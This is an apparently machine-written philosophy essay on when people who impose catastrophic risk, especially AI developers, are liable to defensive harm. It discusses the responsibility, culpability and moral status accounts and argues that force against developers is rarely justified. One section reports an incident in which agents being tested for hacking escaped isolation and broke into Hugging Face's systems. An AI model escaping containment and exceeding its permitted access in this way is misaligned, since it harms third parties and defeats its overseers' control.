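# Liability to defensive harm of those who impose catastrophic risk

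## When defensive harm is permitted: the basic ideas

The ethics of defensive harm concerns when a person may injure or kill someone to stop a threat. Almost everyone except strict pacifists accepts that the victim of a murderous attack may do so. This permission is hard to explain because killing and injuring people are among the clearest wrongs, and a good explanation must also settle the permission's limits. Most explanations rely on the concept of liability. A person is liable to defensive harm when she has no right, in the circumstances, against a certain harm that would help avert a threat. Philosophers developed the concept by considering attackers, soldiers and drivers. They are much less settled on how far it applies to people who impose catastrophic risk, which is a chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or even human extinction.

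### The culpable attacker

A man is trying to kill an innocent woman because he envies her success, and she can save her life only by throwing a grenade that will kill him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a case like this one. Nearly everyone concludes that she may throw the grenade. Most people also believe the stronger claim that the attacker has no complaint. If he survived with injuries, he could not claim compensation from her. If he saw her reaching for the grenade, he could not shoot first and plead self-defence.

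Jeff McMahan, in *Liability, Proportionality, and the Number of Aggressors*, argues that the woman may kill her attacker because he is responsible for the fact that one of them will die, and she is not. As a matter of justice, the harm should therefore fall on him. By his own voluntary and unjustified act, he has forfeited his right against lethal harm in these circumstances. Counting lives does not explain the permission, since one person dies either way. McMahan also rejects other explanations. The justification does not depend on the attacker deserving to die, and he has not consented to be killed. Nor does it depend on the woman's permission to put her own life first, because a stranger with nothing at stake may also kill him on her behalf.

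Philosophers call this a liability justification: the defender harms the attacker without violating any right of his. Theories of self-defence rely heavily on it, as Lang remarks in *What Follows from Defensive Non-Liability?*, but their proponents understand liability differently. Some hold that the attacker forfeits nothing, because he never had a right against harm that would stop him committing murder. Others treat liability more broadly, as a duty to bear a burden however the duty arose, so that a citizen is liable to pay taxes without having done anything wrong. They disagree most about whether a person must be blameworthy, responsible for the threat, or simply its cause to be liable. The envious attacker meets all of these conditions, so his case is a good starting point but a poor guide to harder cases, where a person may meet only some of them.

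### Desert, punishment, consent and damages

Liability differs from desert. McMahan (2005) explains in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* that if someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill her even if nobody has to die. Liability matters only when some harm is unavoidable and somebody has to bear it.

In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan uses a trolley case to test whether someone can be liable to harm that achieves nothing. A murderer is holding down a lever that will send the trolley into his victim, and he has strapped himself to it so that he cannot let go in time. She can send an intensely painful electric shock to the lever, but it will not save her. McMahan asks readers to set aside whether the murderer deserves pain, whether the shock would assert her dignity, and whether it would deter anyone. Without these considerations the shock achieves nothing, and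 he concludes that the murderer is not liable to it. Many people still feel that she would not wrong him by shocking him. McMahan replies that they have probably not managed to set aside the thought that he deserves it. This is plausible, but it seems hard to check.

Defence differs from punishment in the same way. A court fits a sentence to a crime already committed, whereas a defender must fit her force to a harm still to come. Once the police have disarmed the envious attacker and locked him up, he may deserve years in prison, but he is no longer liable to defensive harm for that attack, because there is nothing left to avert. Liability also differs from consent. A boxer who steps into the ring chooses to give up his right against certain punches, but the attacker loses his protection whether or not he agrees.

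Lawyers mostly use "liable" for a duty to pay. Developers of advanced AI already face this kind of liability under tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful injury. According to Lawfare, a developer may owe damages if its system causes physical harm or property damage and the developer was negligent in building, storing or releasing it. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for applying the stricter rule for ultrahazardous activities, under which an operator can owe damages without having been careless. On McMahan's account, tort law distributes harm after the event, while liability to defensive harm distributes it beforehand, when there is still a choice about who will suffer. He also holds that people can be liable to defensive force for a wider range of acts than those for which tort law imposes strict liability, so we cannot infer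 who is morally liable to defensive force from tort law alone.

### The runaway trolley

It sometimes seems permissible to harm a person who is not liable to be harmed. A runaway trolley is heading towards five innocent people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side-track, where it will kill one workman. Many people think she may turn it, although the workman has threatened nobody and has lost none of his rights. If killing him is justified, it is by a lesser-evil justification, which accepts that his right is infringed but appeals to the much greater harm prevented. In McMahan's terms, an agent infringes a right by acting against it with justification and violates it by doing so without justification.

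The workman's surviving right has practical effects. The attacker's family has no claim on the woman with the grenade, but most people think someone owes the workman's family compensation. Some philosophers hold that the workman may resist, even by force, which nobody says of the attacker. The right also makes harming the workman harder to justify. McMahan warns in *Proportionate Defense* against taking the label "lesser evil" literally, since the harm prevented must be substantially greater than the harm done, not just slightly greater.

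This second form of justification weakens quickly if the person doing the harm lacks any of the knowledge that the bystander at the switch has, namely that the trolley is coming, that it will kill five, and that turning it will save them. It is still the more tempting of the two for anyone thinking about catastrophe, because with millions of lives at stake, almost any harm to one person can look like the lesser evil, whether or not that person has done anything wrong.

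### The conditions on defensive force

Liability, then, is only one part of a justification for defensive harm. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, lists four conditions that philosophers generally agree must all be met. The defender must face an unjustified threat, there must be some ground for preferring her interests to those of the person she harms, and the force must be both proportionate to the threat and necessary to avert it.

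McMahan defines an unjust threat as a threat of harm that the victim is not liable to suffer. The grenade in the woman's hand threatens the attacker with death, but not unjustly, so he may not defend himself against it. Most writers accept two grounds of preference, liability and lesser evil. Some add a third, a permission to give extra weight to one's own life or the lives of one's family. Critics object that this permission is hard to limit. They ask why, if a person may kill a blameless stranger who is falling on her, she may not also trample innocent people who are blocking the way out of a fire.

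McMahan distinguishes two kinds of proportionality. Narrow proportionality limits how much harm a defender may do to someone who is liable to some harm. If the only way to avoid a vicious pinch is to kill the pincher, the victim has to put up with the pinch. A defender may sometimes do more harm than the attacker threatens, for example by killing a torturer to prevent torture even where death is the greater harm. But the limit still rules out some harms. McMahan observes that although many people have been liable to lethal harm, nobody has ever been liable to years of continuous torture.

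Wide proportionality limits how much harm one may do to people who are not liable to it, given the good achieved. Suppose the woman's grenade would kill five bystanders along with the attacker. She may not throw it, even if she will otherwise be murdered, because throwing it would shift her misfortune onto five people who are no more responsible for the attack than she is.

Numbers also matter differently under the two limits. Suppose a thousand culpable killers attack one victim in rapid succession, and she can survive only by killing them all. McMahan expects most people to say that she may, because each killer, compared with her one at a time, is liable to lethal harm. Yet he finds the same conclusion implausible if the thousand are responsible for the threat but not to blame for it. Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, would let the deaths of liable people add up until sparing them becomes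 the lesser evil. McMahan instead questions whether each of the thousand is liable at all, since killing any one of them alone would not save the victim.

A defender can sometimes combine a liability justification with a lesser-evil one. Suppose a person is partly responsible for a threat and is liable to harm up to *x*, but only a greater harm, *x* + *n*, would stop it. The extra harm *n* exceeds his liability and so is narrowly disproportionate. McMahan argues that if the threatened harm is great enough, a defender might still justify *n* as the lesser evil. In principle, then, the prospect of a catastrophe could expose a person with a small share of responsibility to a large harm. But this justification for *n* does not depend on what the person did, and he has a right against *n* just as a complete innocent does. McMahan acknowledges the awkward consequence that a lesser-evil argument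 for inflicting *n* on him should also support inflicting it on an innocent person. Many people feel that it would be worse to inflict it on the innocent person, and McMahan leaves the question open.

Defensive force is necessary only if no morally preferable means is available that would avert the threat with a comparable chance of success. A defender judges proportionality by comparing force with doing nothing, and necessity by comparing it with everything else that might work, including retreat, negotiation and calling the police. An act can pass one test and fail the other. Killing an attacker may be proportionate to a threat of murder and still be wrong because breaking his arm would have stopped him.

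In choosing between methods of defence, it matters who would be harmed as well as how badly. A defender who can stop an attacker either by breaking his arm or by a method that spares him but breaks a bystander's finger should break the arm, because the attacker is liable to that injury and the bystander is not liable to any. A defender also need not always choose the surest method. McMahan compares two ways of saving a hundred people from ten murderers. Killing all ten has a 99 per cent chance of success, while a second method is certain to work but kills one murderer and two bystanders. He thinks the rescuer must use the first method and accept the 1 per cent risk of failure. A defender may also have to accept some extra risk to spare an attacker. If killing him would work nine times in ten and breaking his arm only one time in ten, killing him seems necessary. If breaking his arm would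 work seven times in ten, the necessity of killing him becomes doubtful.

Philosophers who agree that unnecessary defensive force is wrong disagree about whether it wrongs the attacker. McMahan describes a victim who could retreat without risk or sacrifice and call the police, who would restrain the man threatening her without harming him. Instead she stays and kills him. McMahan holds that the man was never liable to a killing that served no purpose, so she wrongs him. His opponents say that the man lost his right not to be killed when he threatened her life, so she acts wrongly without wronging him. If she did wrong him, he might seem to have some justification for fighting back, and their view avoids this uncomfortable result. But it makes it hard for them to explain why he has no complaint about a pointless death.

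### Facts and evidence

So far we have assumed that the defender knows everything that matters, but real defenders seldom do. Suppose a man points a gun at you and begins to squeeze the trigger. You both reasonably believe the gun is loaded, but it is empty. You have just enough time to kill him. Are you permitted to?

Philosophers answer by distinguishing two senses of "permissible", which Derek Parfit set out and *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* in The Philosophers' Magazine discusses. An act is permissible in the fact-relative sense if it would be permissible for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is permissible in the evidence-relative sense if it would be permissible if the world were as the available evidence gives the agent decisive reason to believe. Killing the man with the empty gun is permissible only in the evidence-relative sense. McMahan, who generally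 uses the fact-relative sense, says that you would act without justification but with a complete excuse. He adds that the man may still be liable because he is culpably trying to murder you, so this is another case in which liability and permission can differ.

An act can also be right given the facts but wrong given the agent's evidence, as when a thief snatches a baby's sweet out of spite, not knowing that it is poisoned. Most theories of liability use the fact-relative sense. *In Defense of No One* (Bowen and Goodrich 2025) does too, and takes an impermissible act to be one that an agent with full information may not do. This is a reasonable way to build a theory, but it gives little help to a person who has to decide now. Someone who believes that a machine will one day kill millions cannot justify his act by facts that nobody has yet. He has to act on the evidence and take into account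 the chance that he is wrong. The natural method is to compare the harm he would probably do with the harm he would probably prevent, although philosophers dispute whether a simple comparison of expected harms is enough.

### Why the question arises for developers of AI

People ask about AI developers in particular because some of them have described the danger themselves. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* recounts that the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. On several accounts of liability, it matters whether a person could foresee the harm his activity might cause, and these developers cannot easily claim ignorance. But signing the statement shows only that someone takes the risk seriously, not that any system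 will cause a catastrophe or that a particular company makes one more likely. Some developers would also say that they reduce the danger by building carefully what others would build carelessly. If they were right, they might have a justification, which on McMahan's view defeats liability. The theory can therefore help us assess types of developer, such as the reckless and the honestly mistaken, but it cannot establish whether a particular living person is liable.

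Even if a certain type of developer were liable to some harm, it would not follow that anyone may attack him. Liability is always to a particular harm that would avert a particular threat. On McMahan's account, he would not be liable to an injury that left the project running. If a regulator or a court could halt the project, injuring him would be unnecessary and therefore impermissible, whether or not it also wronged him. People near him would not be liable to any harm. Whether a private person may use force against an activity that the state permits is a separate question, which his liability does little to settle.

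A person's liability grows with his responsibility and with the size of the threat, so someone whose part in a risk could never justify physically harming him may still have to pay or to stop. Noema's article, for example, proposes damages for developers who create risks too large for any insurer to cover, to be collected when a system causes a smaller harm that points to the larger one. A ban on training a certain sort of system would instead take away an opportunity, perhaps a very valuable one. A developer could be liable to both and keep her full right against physical injury.

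## The careful driver who loses control: responsibility for permitted risks

In McMahan's Conscientious Driver case, a woman who keeps her car in good repair and always drives carefully is on her way to the cinema when a freak fault sends the car out of control towards a pedestrian. The car will kill him unless he blows it up with a grenade, which will kill her. Unlike the envious attacker, the driver wishes nobody any harm, and she has taken every precaution anyone could ask of her. If she is liable to be killed, then blameless people can be liable to defensive harm. In that case, an AI developer who obeys the law and takes care could not rely on his good conduct alone to protect him from liability.

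### Why the cost might fall on the driver

McMahan thinks the driver is liable. He argues that she knew, as drivers do, that even a well-kept car occasionally goes out of control and can then kill someone. She could have stayed at home, but she chose to drive for purposes of her own. By bad luck, the small risk she took has become a threat, and now either she or the pedestrian will die. Since they cannot split the harm, McMahan concludes that it is fairer for her to bear all of it, because she chose to do something that endangers other people and the pedestrian did not.

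McMahan claims only a little for this argument. The pedestrian could also have prevented the accident by staying at home, and McMahan admits that the difference between the pedestrian and the driver is "of comparatively slight moral significance". This difference settles the matter only because one of them has to bear all the harm. Suppose the pedestrian could instead defend himself in a way that injured the driver without killing her but left him with a modest injury too. McMahan thinks the pedestrian might have to accept that injury, and might wrong the driver by killing her instead.

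Under McMahan's general theory, known as the responsibility account, people become liable when they bear moral responsibility for an unjust threat and the act that created it lacks fact-relative justification. The driver meets this condition because it is impermissible, given all the facts, to make a journey that will kill a pedestrian, even though nobody could have known beforehand that it would. Her blameworthiness still affects how much harm she is liable to. If she had been drunk, the pedestrian would have been permitted to harm her more to escape the same injury. Philosophers call the careful driver a minimally responsible threatener because she knowingly took a small, reasonable risk and through bad luck came to threaten someone.

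### What the driver could foresee

The responsibility account depends on a test of when a person is responsible for a threat. Otsuka (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing*, sets three conditions: the person's mind is sound, she controls what she does, and she knows what will probably follow from it. In his example, you are about to shake a foreign dignitary's hand when somebody projects a realistic hologram of a pistol onto yours. The dignitary, who is used to threats on her life, draws a gun to shoot you. Otsuka holds her responsible because she meets all three conditions, but he does not blame her, because she has good reason to believe that you are an assassin. By contrast, a person whom a tornado has knocked unconscious and hurled towards you is no more responsible for your danger than a bystander is, and Otsuka thinks you may not kill him to save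 yourself.

In the published version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Otsuka words the last condition differently: the threatener must be aware of how dangerous her action is. This helps those who think the careful driver is liable. She was not aware that she was likely to kill anyone, since she would probably just reach the cinema, but she was aware that driving is dangerous. Her liability therefore depends on how much danger a person must be aware of to meet this condition.

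McMahan tests this with a case called Cell Phone. A villain has tied you to a bomb and secretly rigged a stranger's phone so that the bomb will explode when the stranger next presses "send". The stranger, who is of sound mind and acting freely, is about to make a call that will kill you as surely as the car will kill the pedestrian. McMahan says the stranger is not liable, because pressing a button on a phone is not the kind of act that people know to be risky for others. McMahan allows that you might have some other justification for killing the stranger, but you could not claim that the stranger had lost his right to life.

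Critics doubt that this difference matters so much. A phone could be rigged, though this is even less likely than a fatal skid. It seems odd that a small difference between two tiny probabilities should decide who keeps the right not to be killed.

*Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm* (Burri 2020) presents a dilemma about what counts as "foreseeable" harm. If it means harm that would surprise nobody, the driver could not foresee killing the pedestrian, because she would rightly have been astonished to learn that she was about to. If it means any harm a person can conceive of, then freak accidents with telephones and light switches are foreseeable too. A numerical cut-off does not help much, because the probability of harm depends on which cases we count. Burri imagines an experienced owner walking a gentle dog, and asks whether the chance of serious injury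 to someone else exceeds one in a million per hour. The rate among experienced walkers of gentle dogs in 2018 may differ from the rate between 2008 and 2018, and neither is uniquely the right one for this walk.

Burri's solution is to ask whether an activity comes with duties of care. People may drive only if they have learned how, keep to a sensible speed and stay sober, so driving is a risk-imposing activity even when someone does it well. Switching on a hall light is not, because it requires no precautions. She adds that the harm must come from one of the dangers that the precautions are meant to control. If the noise of a car passing at a moderate speed startles a heart patient on his porch and causes a heart attack, the driver is not responsible for it. Her test seems the best available way to distinguish the driver from the caller. It is also easier to apply than a test of probability,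 since people usually know which precautions they have to take, even when they don't know how likely an accident is.

### Whether so little responsibility is enough

Even if the driver is responsible and the caller is not, her responsibility may be too slight to make her liable to be killed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lazar objects that taking a foreseeable risk and then having bizarre bad luck is not enough to remove a protection as weighty as the one against being killed. He also denies that the driver and the pedestrian differ much, since the pedestrian knew that cars sometimes leave the road and walked beside one anyway. If both helped to bring about a situation in which somebody must die, perhaps they should toss a coin.

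Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, answers the point about the pedestrian by imagining the accident in a poor village where cars rarely come. There are many villagers and few cars, so the driver is much more likely to hit somebody than any particular villager is to be hit. Unlike the driver, a villager who goes for a walk there has not taken a significant gamble. Bazargan also distinguishes gambling with one's own life from gambling with other people's lives, which weakens the comparison even on a busy street.

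Burri extends the objection by asking why it should be fair for people to bear the consequences of their choices at all. Defenders of the responsibility account usually rely on luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for people to be worse off than others through bad luck but not through their own voluntary choices. Burri argues that this view supports the pedestrian only under demanding conditions. Suppose the driver has a disability that makes walking painful, dislikes driving because of its risks, and drives only because her life would be much poorer if she did not, while the pedestrian is healthy and loves to walk. It is hard to see why fairness requires the driver to bear the consequences of a risk she would gladly have avoided.

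Suppose everyone in a society drives about equally often. The pedestrian has then made the same choices and taken the same risks as the driver, and the only difference is that the driver's car failed and his did not. Burri compares them to two investors who do the same research and buy shares, after which one gains and the other loses. Their choices do not explain why the loser should be worse off.

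Burri also points out that a society could make drivers bear the burden of faultless accidents or leave that burden with whoever suffers it. As long as everyone has equally good options and knows the rules, either arrangement is compatible with holding people responsible for their choices, so choosing between them requires a further moral reason. She doubts that these conditions generally hold in actual societies, and suggests that blame, rather than responsibility alone, makes people liable.

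Her argument is strong against anyone who tries to derive the driver's liability from luck egalitarianism alone. It is weaker as a defence of every blameless risk-taker, because much of its appeal comes from cases in which the driver and the pedestrian are alike or the driver is worse off. When one person makes a good living by taking risks that another merely endures, there is a stronger case for basing liability on responsibility for choices.

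### Useful practices and the right not to be harmed

Jonathan Quong defends the driver differently. He accepts that she threatens the pedestrian's life but denies that she threatens his rights. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains his view, the benefits of allowing people to drive carefully are so large that the practice is justified despite its risks, so we have no right that others refrain from it. When she drives to the cinema, then, she does not treat the pedestrian as if he lacked a right that he has, and on Quong's theory she keeps her own right against harm. Quong still allows the pedestrian to defend himself, because he holds that a person may give special weight to his own life, even against someone who is not liable. That permission covers only saving oneself, so it gives a stranger no similar ground for killing the driver.

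Helen Frowe, whom the Encyclopedia cites as a critic of this argument, objects that Quong counts the risk of one journey but the benefits of all of them. If the road is icy, the driver cannot excuse herself by pointing out that driving is generally safe. By the same reasoning, she should not be able to justify a trip to the cinema by pointing to the benefits of buses and delivery vans. Someone riding for pleasure, whose horse is as likely to bolt and kill a pedestrian as her car is to kill one, seems no more or less justified than the driver, although most people gain nothing from horse-riding.

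Frowe instead separates the right not to be put at risk from the right not to be harmed. The pedestrian cannot reasonably demand that other people never drive, because a life without any risky activities would be very restricted, but he can demand that they not make him bear the harm their driving causes. On this view, a person may take small risks for her own benefit if she is willing to bear the harm when they go wrong. A blameless driver whose brakes fail and who flattens a neighbour's fence should pay for the fence. If the neighbour could have saved it by denting her car, the driver would have had no legitimate complaint.

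Quong replies that defensive force is a poor way of distributing losses, since many victims have no chance to defend themselves. Frowe answers that these victims can claim compensation instead, and that both remedies rest on the same idea about who should bear the loss. This answer works well for fences but is less convincing for deaths, because nobody can compensate a dead pedestrian. That is also why Frowe thinks the pedestrian should be free to defend himself rather than wait for a remedy afterwards.

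Bazargan uses a similar case to argue against the claim that anyone who does everything morality requires is free of liability. An injured walker, bleeding badly, breaks into an empty cabin to find bandages. He is justified in doing so, but he still owes the owner for the window and the supplies. Making him pay may be unfair, since he acted rightly, but making the owner pay would be more unfair. The case shows that a person can owe compensation for a permitted act. It does not follow that the careful driver may be killed, since paying for a window is a much smaller burden than losing one's life.

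### Partial liability

Bazargan thinks the careful driver is liable to some harm but not to death. He sets out the reasoning in an earlier paper, Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*. On what he calls the simple account, whichever person is more responsible for a threat is liable to the whole of the harm, however small the difference in responsibility. He considers this draconian, because whenever only killing will stop a threatener, any degree of responsibility at all is enough to make her liable to be killed. On his own complex account, a person is liable to no more than the harm she threatens multiplied by her degree of responsibility for it:

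maximum liability = harm threatened × degree of responsibility

Nobody knows how to measure harm or responsibility exactly, but invented figures show how the formula works. If death counts as 100 units of harm and the driver bears 5 per cent of full responsibility, she is liable to at most 5 units, perhaps a broken finger. If breaking her finger would stop the car, the pedestrian may do so without infringing her rights. If only the grenade would stop it, he would inflict 100 units, 95 more than she is liable to.

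Bazargan still thinks the pedestrian may throw the grenade. He justifies the harm beyond the driver's liability as the lesser evil, arguing that it is better to kill someone liable to substantial harm than to let her kill someone liable to none. But with the figures above, the difference between these outcomes is small. Lesser-evil justifications usually require the harm prevented to be much greater than the harm done, and here one person dies either way. Raising the driver's responsibility would increase the difference, but then she would no longer be only minimally responsible. The complex account is more believable about what she is liable to than about why he may kill her.

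### The careful developer

Consider a developer of sound mind, in control of what he does, who complies with every law that applies to him, tests his systems before releasing them and guards them well. If he knows that systems of the kind he builds might do serious harm, he also meets Otsuka's condition of awareness. He meets Burri's test too, if it is permissible to build such systems only while taking precautions such as testing them for dangerous abilities and containing them. If one of his systems then threatened people through a danger that those precautions were meant to control, he would be responsible for the threat in much the same way as the careful driver. His compliance with the law would count against blaming him, but it would not distinguish him from the driver, who also complied.

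The developer might answer that he builds AI to cure diseases, whereas the driver was only going to see a film. McMahan discusses an ambulance driver who loses control on the way to an accident, and he admits that many people would hesitate to call her liable. But he finds no principled line between her and someone taking a child to the doctor, a sick dog to the vet or a paper to a philosophy conference. He also points out that reaching the accident is not important enough to justify knowingly killing a pedestrian, so her journey lacks fact-relative justification despite its admirable purpose. Likewise, a developer's good intentions would not protect him from liability if his system were about to kill people and its benefits did not justify their deaths.

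If the benefits did justify the deaths, he would not be liable, but the people he endangered might still be free to resist. McMahan compares this case to that of a pilot in a just war whose justified raid on a military target will also kill innocent civilians nearby. He thinks the civilians may shoot the pilot down, although the pilot is not liable to be killed. He also thinks that third parties, other things being equal, may not help them.

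Several differences between driving and developing AI weaken the developer's defence. Quong's argument relies on the practice being worth its risks to the people exposed to them, including non-drivers who eat food delivered by lorry. AI may come to benefit people as widely, but people whose lives it endangers need more than the hope of sharing in its benefits later. If the main gains go to the owners and customers of a few companies, Quong's reasoning does little to justify the risk to everyone else.

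Driving is also largely reciprocal. Most adults in a rich country drive or ride in cars, and on another day the pedestrian might have been at the wheel. Burri's objection to holding the driver responsible is most persuasive under these conditions. But only a few people build the most powerful AI systems, and the rest of the world cannot impose a similar risk on them. The developer is therefore closer to the driver in Bazargan's village, where a few people create the danger and many live with it. The developer is also unlikely to resemble Burri's disabled driver, who would lose much of what makes her life good if she gave up driving. A skilled engineer can usually find other rewarding work.

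Consent distinguishes the driver from the developer less than one might expect, since the pedestrian never agreed to be run over either. But people know the rules of the road, can vote out the government that sets them, and can keep away from busy streets if they dislike traffic. They cannot similarly avoid a catastrophe that might kill millions, and people in most countries have no vote on the laws that govern the developer. Burri's condition that everybody should know in advance who will bear the costs is also hard to meet for a harm that has never happened. This protects the developer to some extent, because it is less fair to impose a cost on him if nobody told him he would be expected to bear it.

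The largest difference is scale. Frowe would permit risky activities to people who are willing to bear the harm when things go wrong. A driver can pay for a fence, and in the worst case her life can be weighed against the pedestrian's. No developer can bear the harm of a million deaths, and after a catastrophe there might be no court in which to claim compensation. Frowe's condition therefore seems to be a stronger reason for forbidding his activity, or for requiring safeguards and insurance before he begins, than for harming him. Scale also creates a problem for Bazargan's formula. If harms to different victims add up, even 1 per cent of the responsibility for a million deaths comes to far more than one death, and the limit meant to protect minimally responsible people no longer does so. This calculation assumes an actual threat to a million people, not a small chance of one.

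### A risk is not yet a threat

The careful driver becomes a threat only when the car skids. Until then she is one of millions of drivers imposing a tiny risk. Suppose that one careful journey in a million kills a pedestrian. Someone who blew up careful drivers to remove this risk would kill about a million of them for each pedestrian he saved. Hardly any of his victims would have been responsible for an unjust threat, because hardly any would ever have posed one.

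Quong objects that the responsibility account might make people liable for harmless acts such as voting, because a voter can foresee a slight chance that her party will do something terrible. Frowe answers that taking a risk does not by itself make anyone liable to defensive harm. A risk-taker becomes liable only when the risk would otherwise lead to an unjust harm and using force against her would prevent it. McMahan's definition also implies this, since it requires responsibility for an unjust threat.

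A developer whose system may never cause a catastrophe resembles a driver who has not lost control of his car. If the system would never in fact have caused one, he is not responsible for any catastrophic threat, and anyone who injured him to prevent it would violate his right. All the ways in which his position is worse than the driver's affect what he would be liable to if the threat arose, but they do not turn the risk into a threat.

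Someone may object that a skid is visible, whereas a catastrophe might not be noticed until it is too late to prevent. This objection has some merit. McMahan regards a journey that will end in a fatal skid as unjustified from the start, and if a developer's system really were going to kill millions unless somebody stopped him today, he might already be liable to some harm. But nobody can know this. A person who attacks a developer now has to choose among people whose work looks much alike on the evidence, and some or all of them may not be responsible for any such threat. He cannot show that his victim has lost a right not to be harmed. McMahan finds it hard to say when force is permissible even against someone who intends to commit a murder in the future, and the careful developer has no such intention.

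An early warning also makes force harder to justify because it leaves more ways to prevent the harm without hurting anybody. The grenade is a last resort for a pedestrian with two seconds to spare. Someone who learned at breakfast that the driver's car would skid that evening could tell her or take her keys, and someone with several years' warning would also have far more options than the pedestrian.

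Imposing a risk on people can still wrong them before any harm occurs. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, describes a woman who enters her sleeping housemate's room and plays Russian roulette with her. The chamber is empty, and she never does it again. Almost everyone thinks she did something seriously wrong, and many would say that a witness could have used force to stop her. Bowen argues that being put at risk is not in itself a harm, or is one only in a small range of cases. This makes the witness's permission hard to explain, because proportionality normally compares the harm a defender does with the harm he averts, and here there was no harm to avert. A reckless developer who exposed the public to a large risk for the thrill or the money would be more like the woman with the gun than like the careful driver. The natural response to her is to take away the gun, and the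 equivalent for the developer would be to order him to stop or take control of the dangerous system, neither of which requires injuring him.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a foreseeable risk did turn into harm. Agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI described the episode in August in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated it independently and reported the same month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although the test was supposed to keep them isolated. The break-in killed nobody and was nothing like a catastrophe. But a company that tests how well its agents can hack has a duty to contain them, so its precautions are there to prevent exactly this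 kind of escape. On Burri's test, a developer in this position is responsible for the resulting threat whether or not it was careless.

On the responsibility account, such a developer should bear the costs of the intrusion instead of the company that suffered it. During the attack, the victim could have blocked the agents or shut them down, even if this ruined an expensive experiment, and the developer would have had no right to stop it. Afterwards the developer would owe the victim the cost of repairs and investigation, for the same reason that Bazargan's walker owes the owner of the cabin for the window. It should also pay to prevent a repetition. Axios reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. A developer can be liable to a delay like this, which takes money and time.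 But the attack is over, so injuring an employee now could not be a defence against it, and responsibility for a break-in does not make anyone responsible for a catastrophe that has not begun.

The incident changes what later developers can foresee. Anyone who runs a similar test now knows that agents can escape an environment meant to contain them, so precautions that looked reasonable in June may be negligent today. Similarly, a driver whose brakes have failed once can foresee that they may fail again if she doesn't have them repaired.

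## The homeowner who mistakes a visitor for a murderer: blame, respect and causation

In McMahan's case known as Mistake, a woman hears on the news that a dangerous murderer has escaped from the local prison. The murderer's identical twin, an innocent man who knows nothing of the escape, breaks down near her house and rings the bell to ask to use the phone. She takes him for his brother and aims her shotgun at him. Unlike the careful driver, who never means to hit anyone, the homeowner means to shoot the man at her door, and she would have every right to if he were the murderer. Some AI developers might similarly defend their dangerous work by saying they honestly believe it protects people.

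Writers usually compare the case of the mistaken homeowner with one invented by the political philosopher Robert Nozick. The wind blows a woman down a well. You are at the bottom, and she will crush you to death unless you vaporise her with your ray gun. If you do nothing, she will survive the fall.

Neither woman is to blame. On the responsibility account, the homeowner is liable because she is of sound mind, controls her actions and knows that shotguns kill. The falling woman is not liable, because she is no more responsible for your danger than a bystander would be. Three rival accounts classify the women differently because they base liability on blame, on respect for other people's rights, or simply on what a person is about to cause.

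### Blame

The legal philosopher Kimberly Ferzan defends the culpability account, on which a person is liable for posing an unjust threat only if she is to blame for it or is open to similar moral criticism. On this account the envious attacker is liable, but the homeowner, the careful driver and the falling woman are not.

This account is most attractive when a person has done what she ought to have done on her evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of Mistake in which the escaped twin is a notorious child-killer and the homeowner has a child to protect. Parents must defend their children from murderers if they can, so on her evidence she has to shoot. Defenders of the responsibility account usually say that people like her have gambled and should bear the consequences when the gamble goes badly. But people choose whether to gamble, and she had no acceptable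 alternative. It seems unfair for her to lose her right to life by doing what any decent parent would do. Quong thinks she is liable anyway.

The innocent visitor poses a problem for the culpability account. If the homeowner keeps all her rights, the visitor cannot claim that she has lost her protection against being harmed by him, although he has done nothing except ring a doorbell. Ferzan's supporters could grant him a special permission to put his own life first. But the homeowner would then have the same permission to shoot back. Many people also think that a neighbour who can tell the twins apart may step in to save the visitor, and this permission would not allow that, since the neighbour's own life is not in danger.

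Bowen and Goodrich add that if blame were necessary for liability, nobody could be liable for acting under duress, acting from innocent ignorance, or taking a permissible risk that went wrong. They also say that Ferzan argues mainly by criticising other views and answering objections, and offers little positive argument that blame is necessary. Her case is therefore only as strong as those criticisms. These points do not refute her, though, since every account in this debate has some unwelcome results.

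Even philosophers who reject the culpability account often think that blame affects how much harm a person is liable to. Quong denies this too. He imagines Dave, who decides to mug somebody and has no excuse, and Eric, who is about to commit an identical mugging under mild pressure from others. Quong finds it hard to believe that Dave's victim may inflict an injury in self-defence that Eric's victim may not. He concludes that the importance of the threatened right sets the limit on defensive harm. The example is persuasive, but the difference in blame is small, and it would probably persuade fewer people if Eric were entirely innocent.

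### Respect

On Quong's own theory, the moral status account, a person is liable if she is responsible for a threat and treats her victim as if he lacked a right that he has. Shooting a man on your doorstep is permissible only if he has lost his right not to be shot. The homeowner's evidence suggests that the visitor has lost this right, but he hasn't, so she is liable. Quong thinks the careful driver makes no such assumption about the pedestrian, because nobody has a right that others refrain from careful driving.

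Quong's condition concerns how a person treats someone else, whatever her beliefs or motives, so a completely blameless person can satisfy it, as Lang (2022) points out in *Defensive Liability and the Moral Status Account*. The account also fits the visitor's complaint rather well. He would object that the homeowner was about to kill him as though he were a murderer, not that she had gambled and lost. The account also avoids implying that someone can lose her right to life through a tiny risk and extraordinary bad luck, a claim that troubles critics of the responsibility account.

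Bolinger argues that certain reasonable mistakes in self-defence do not violate the rights of the apparent aggressor. She explains this by our entitlement to a fair distribution of the risk of unjust harm, and suggests that a social norm about signals determines what we owe one another. On a view like hers, a person who gives the recognised signs of an attack may have no complaint if someone takes him for an attacker. The twin has given no such sign, so her argument probably does not clear the homeowner of violating the twin's rights, though it might clear defenders whose victims behaved more alarmingly.

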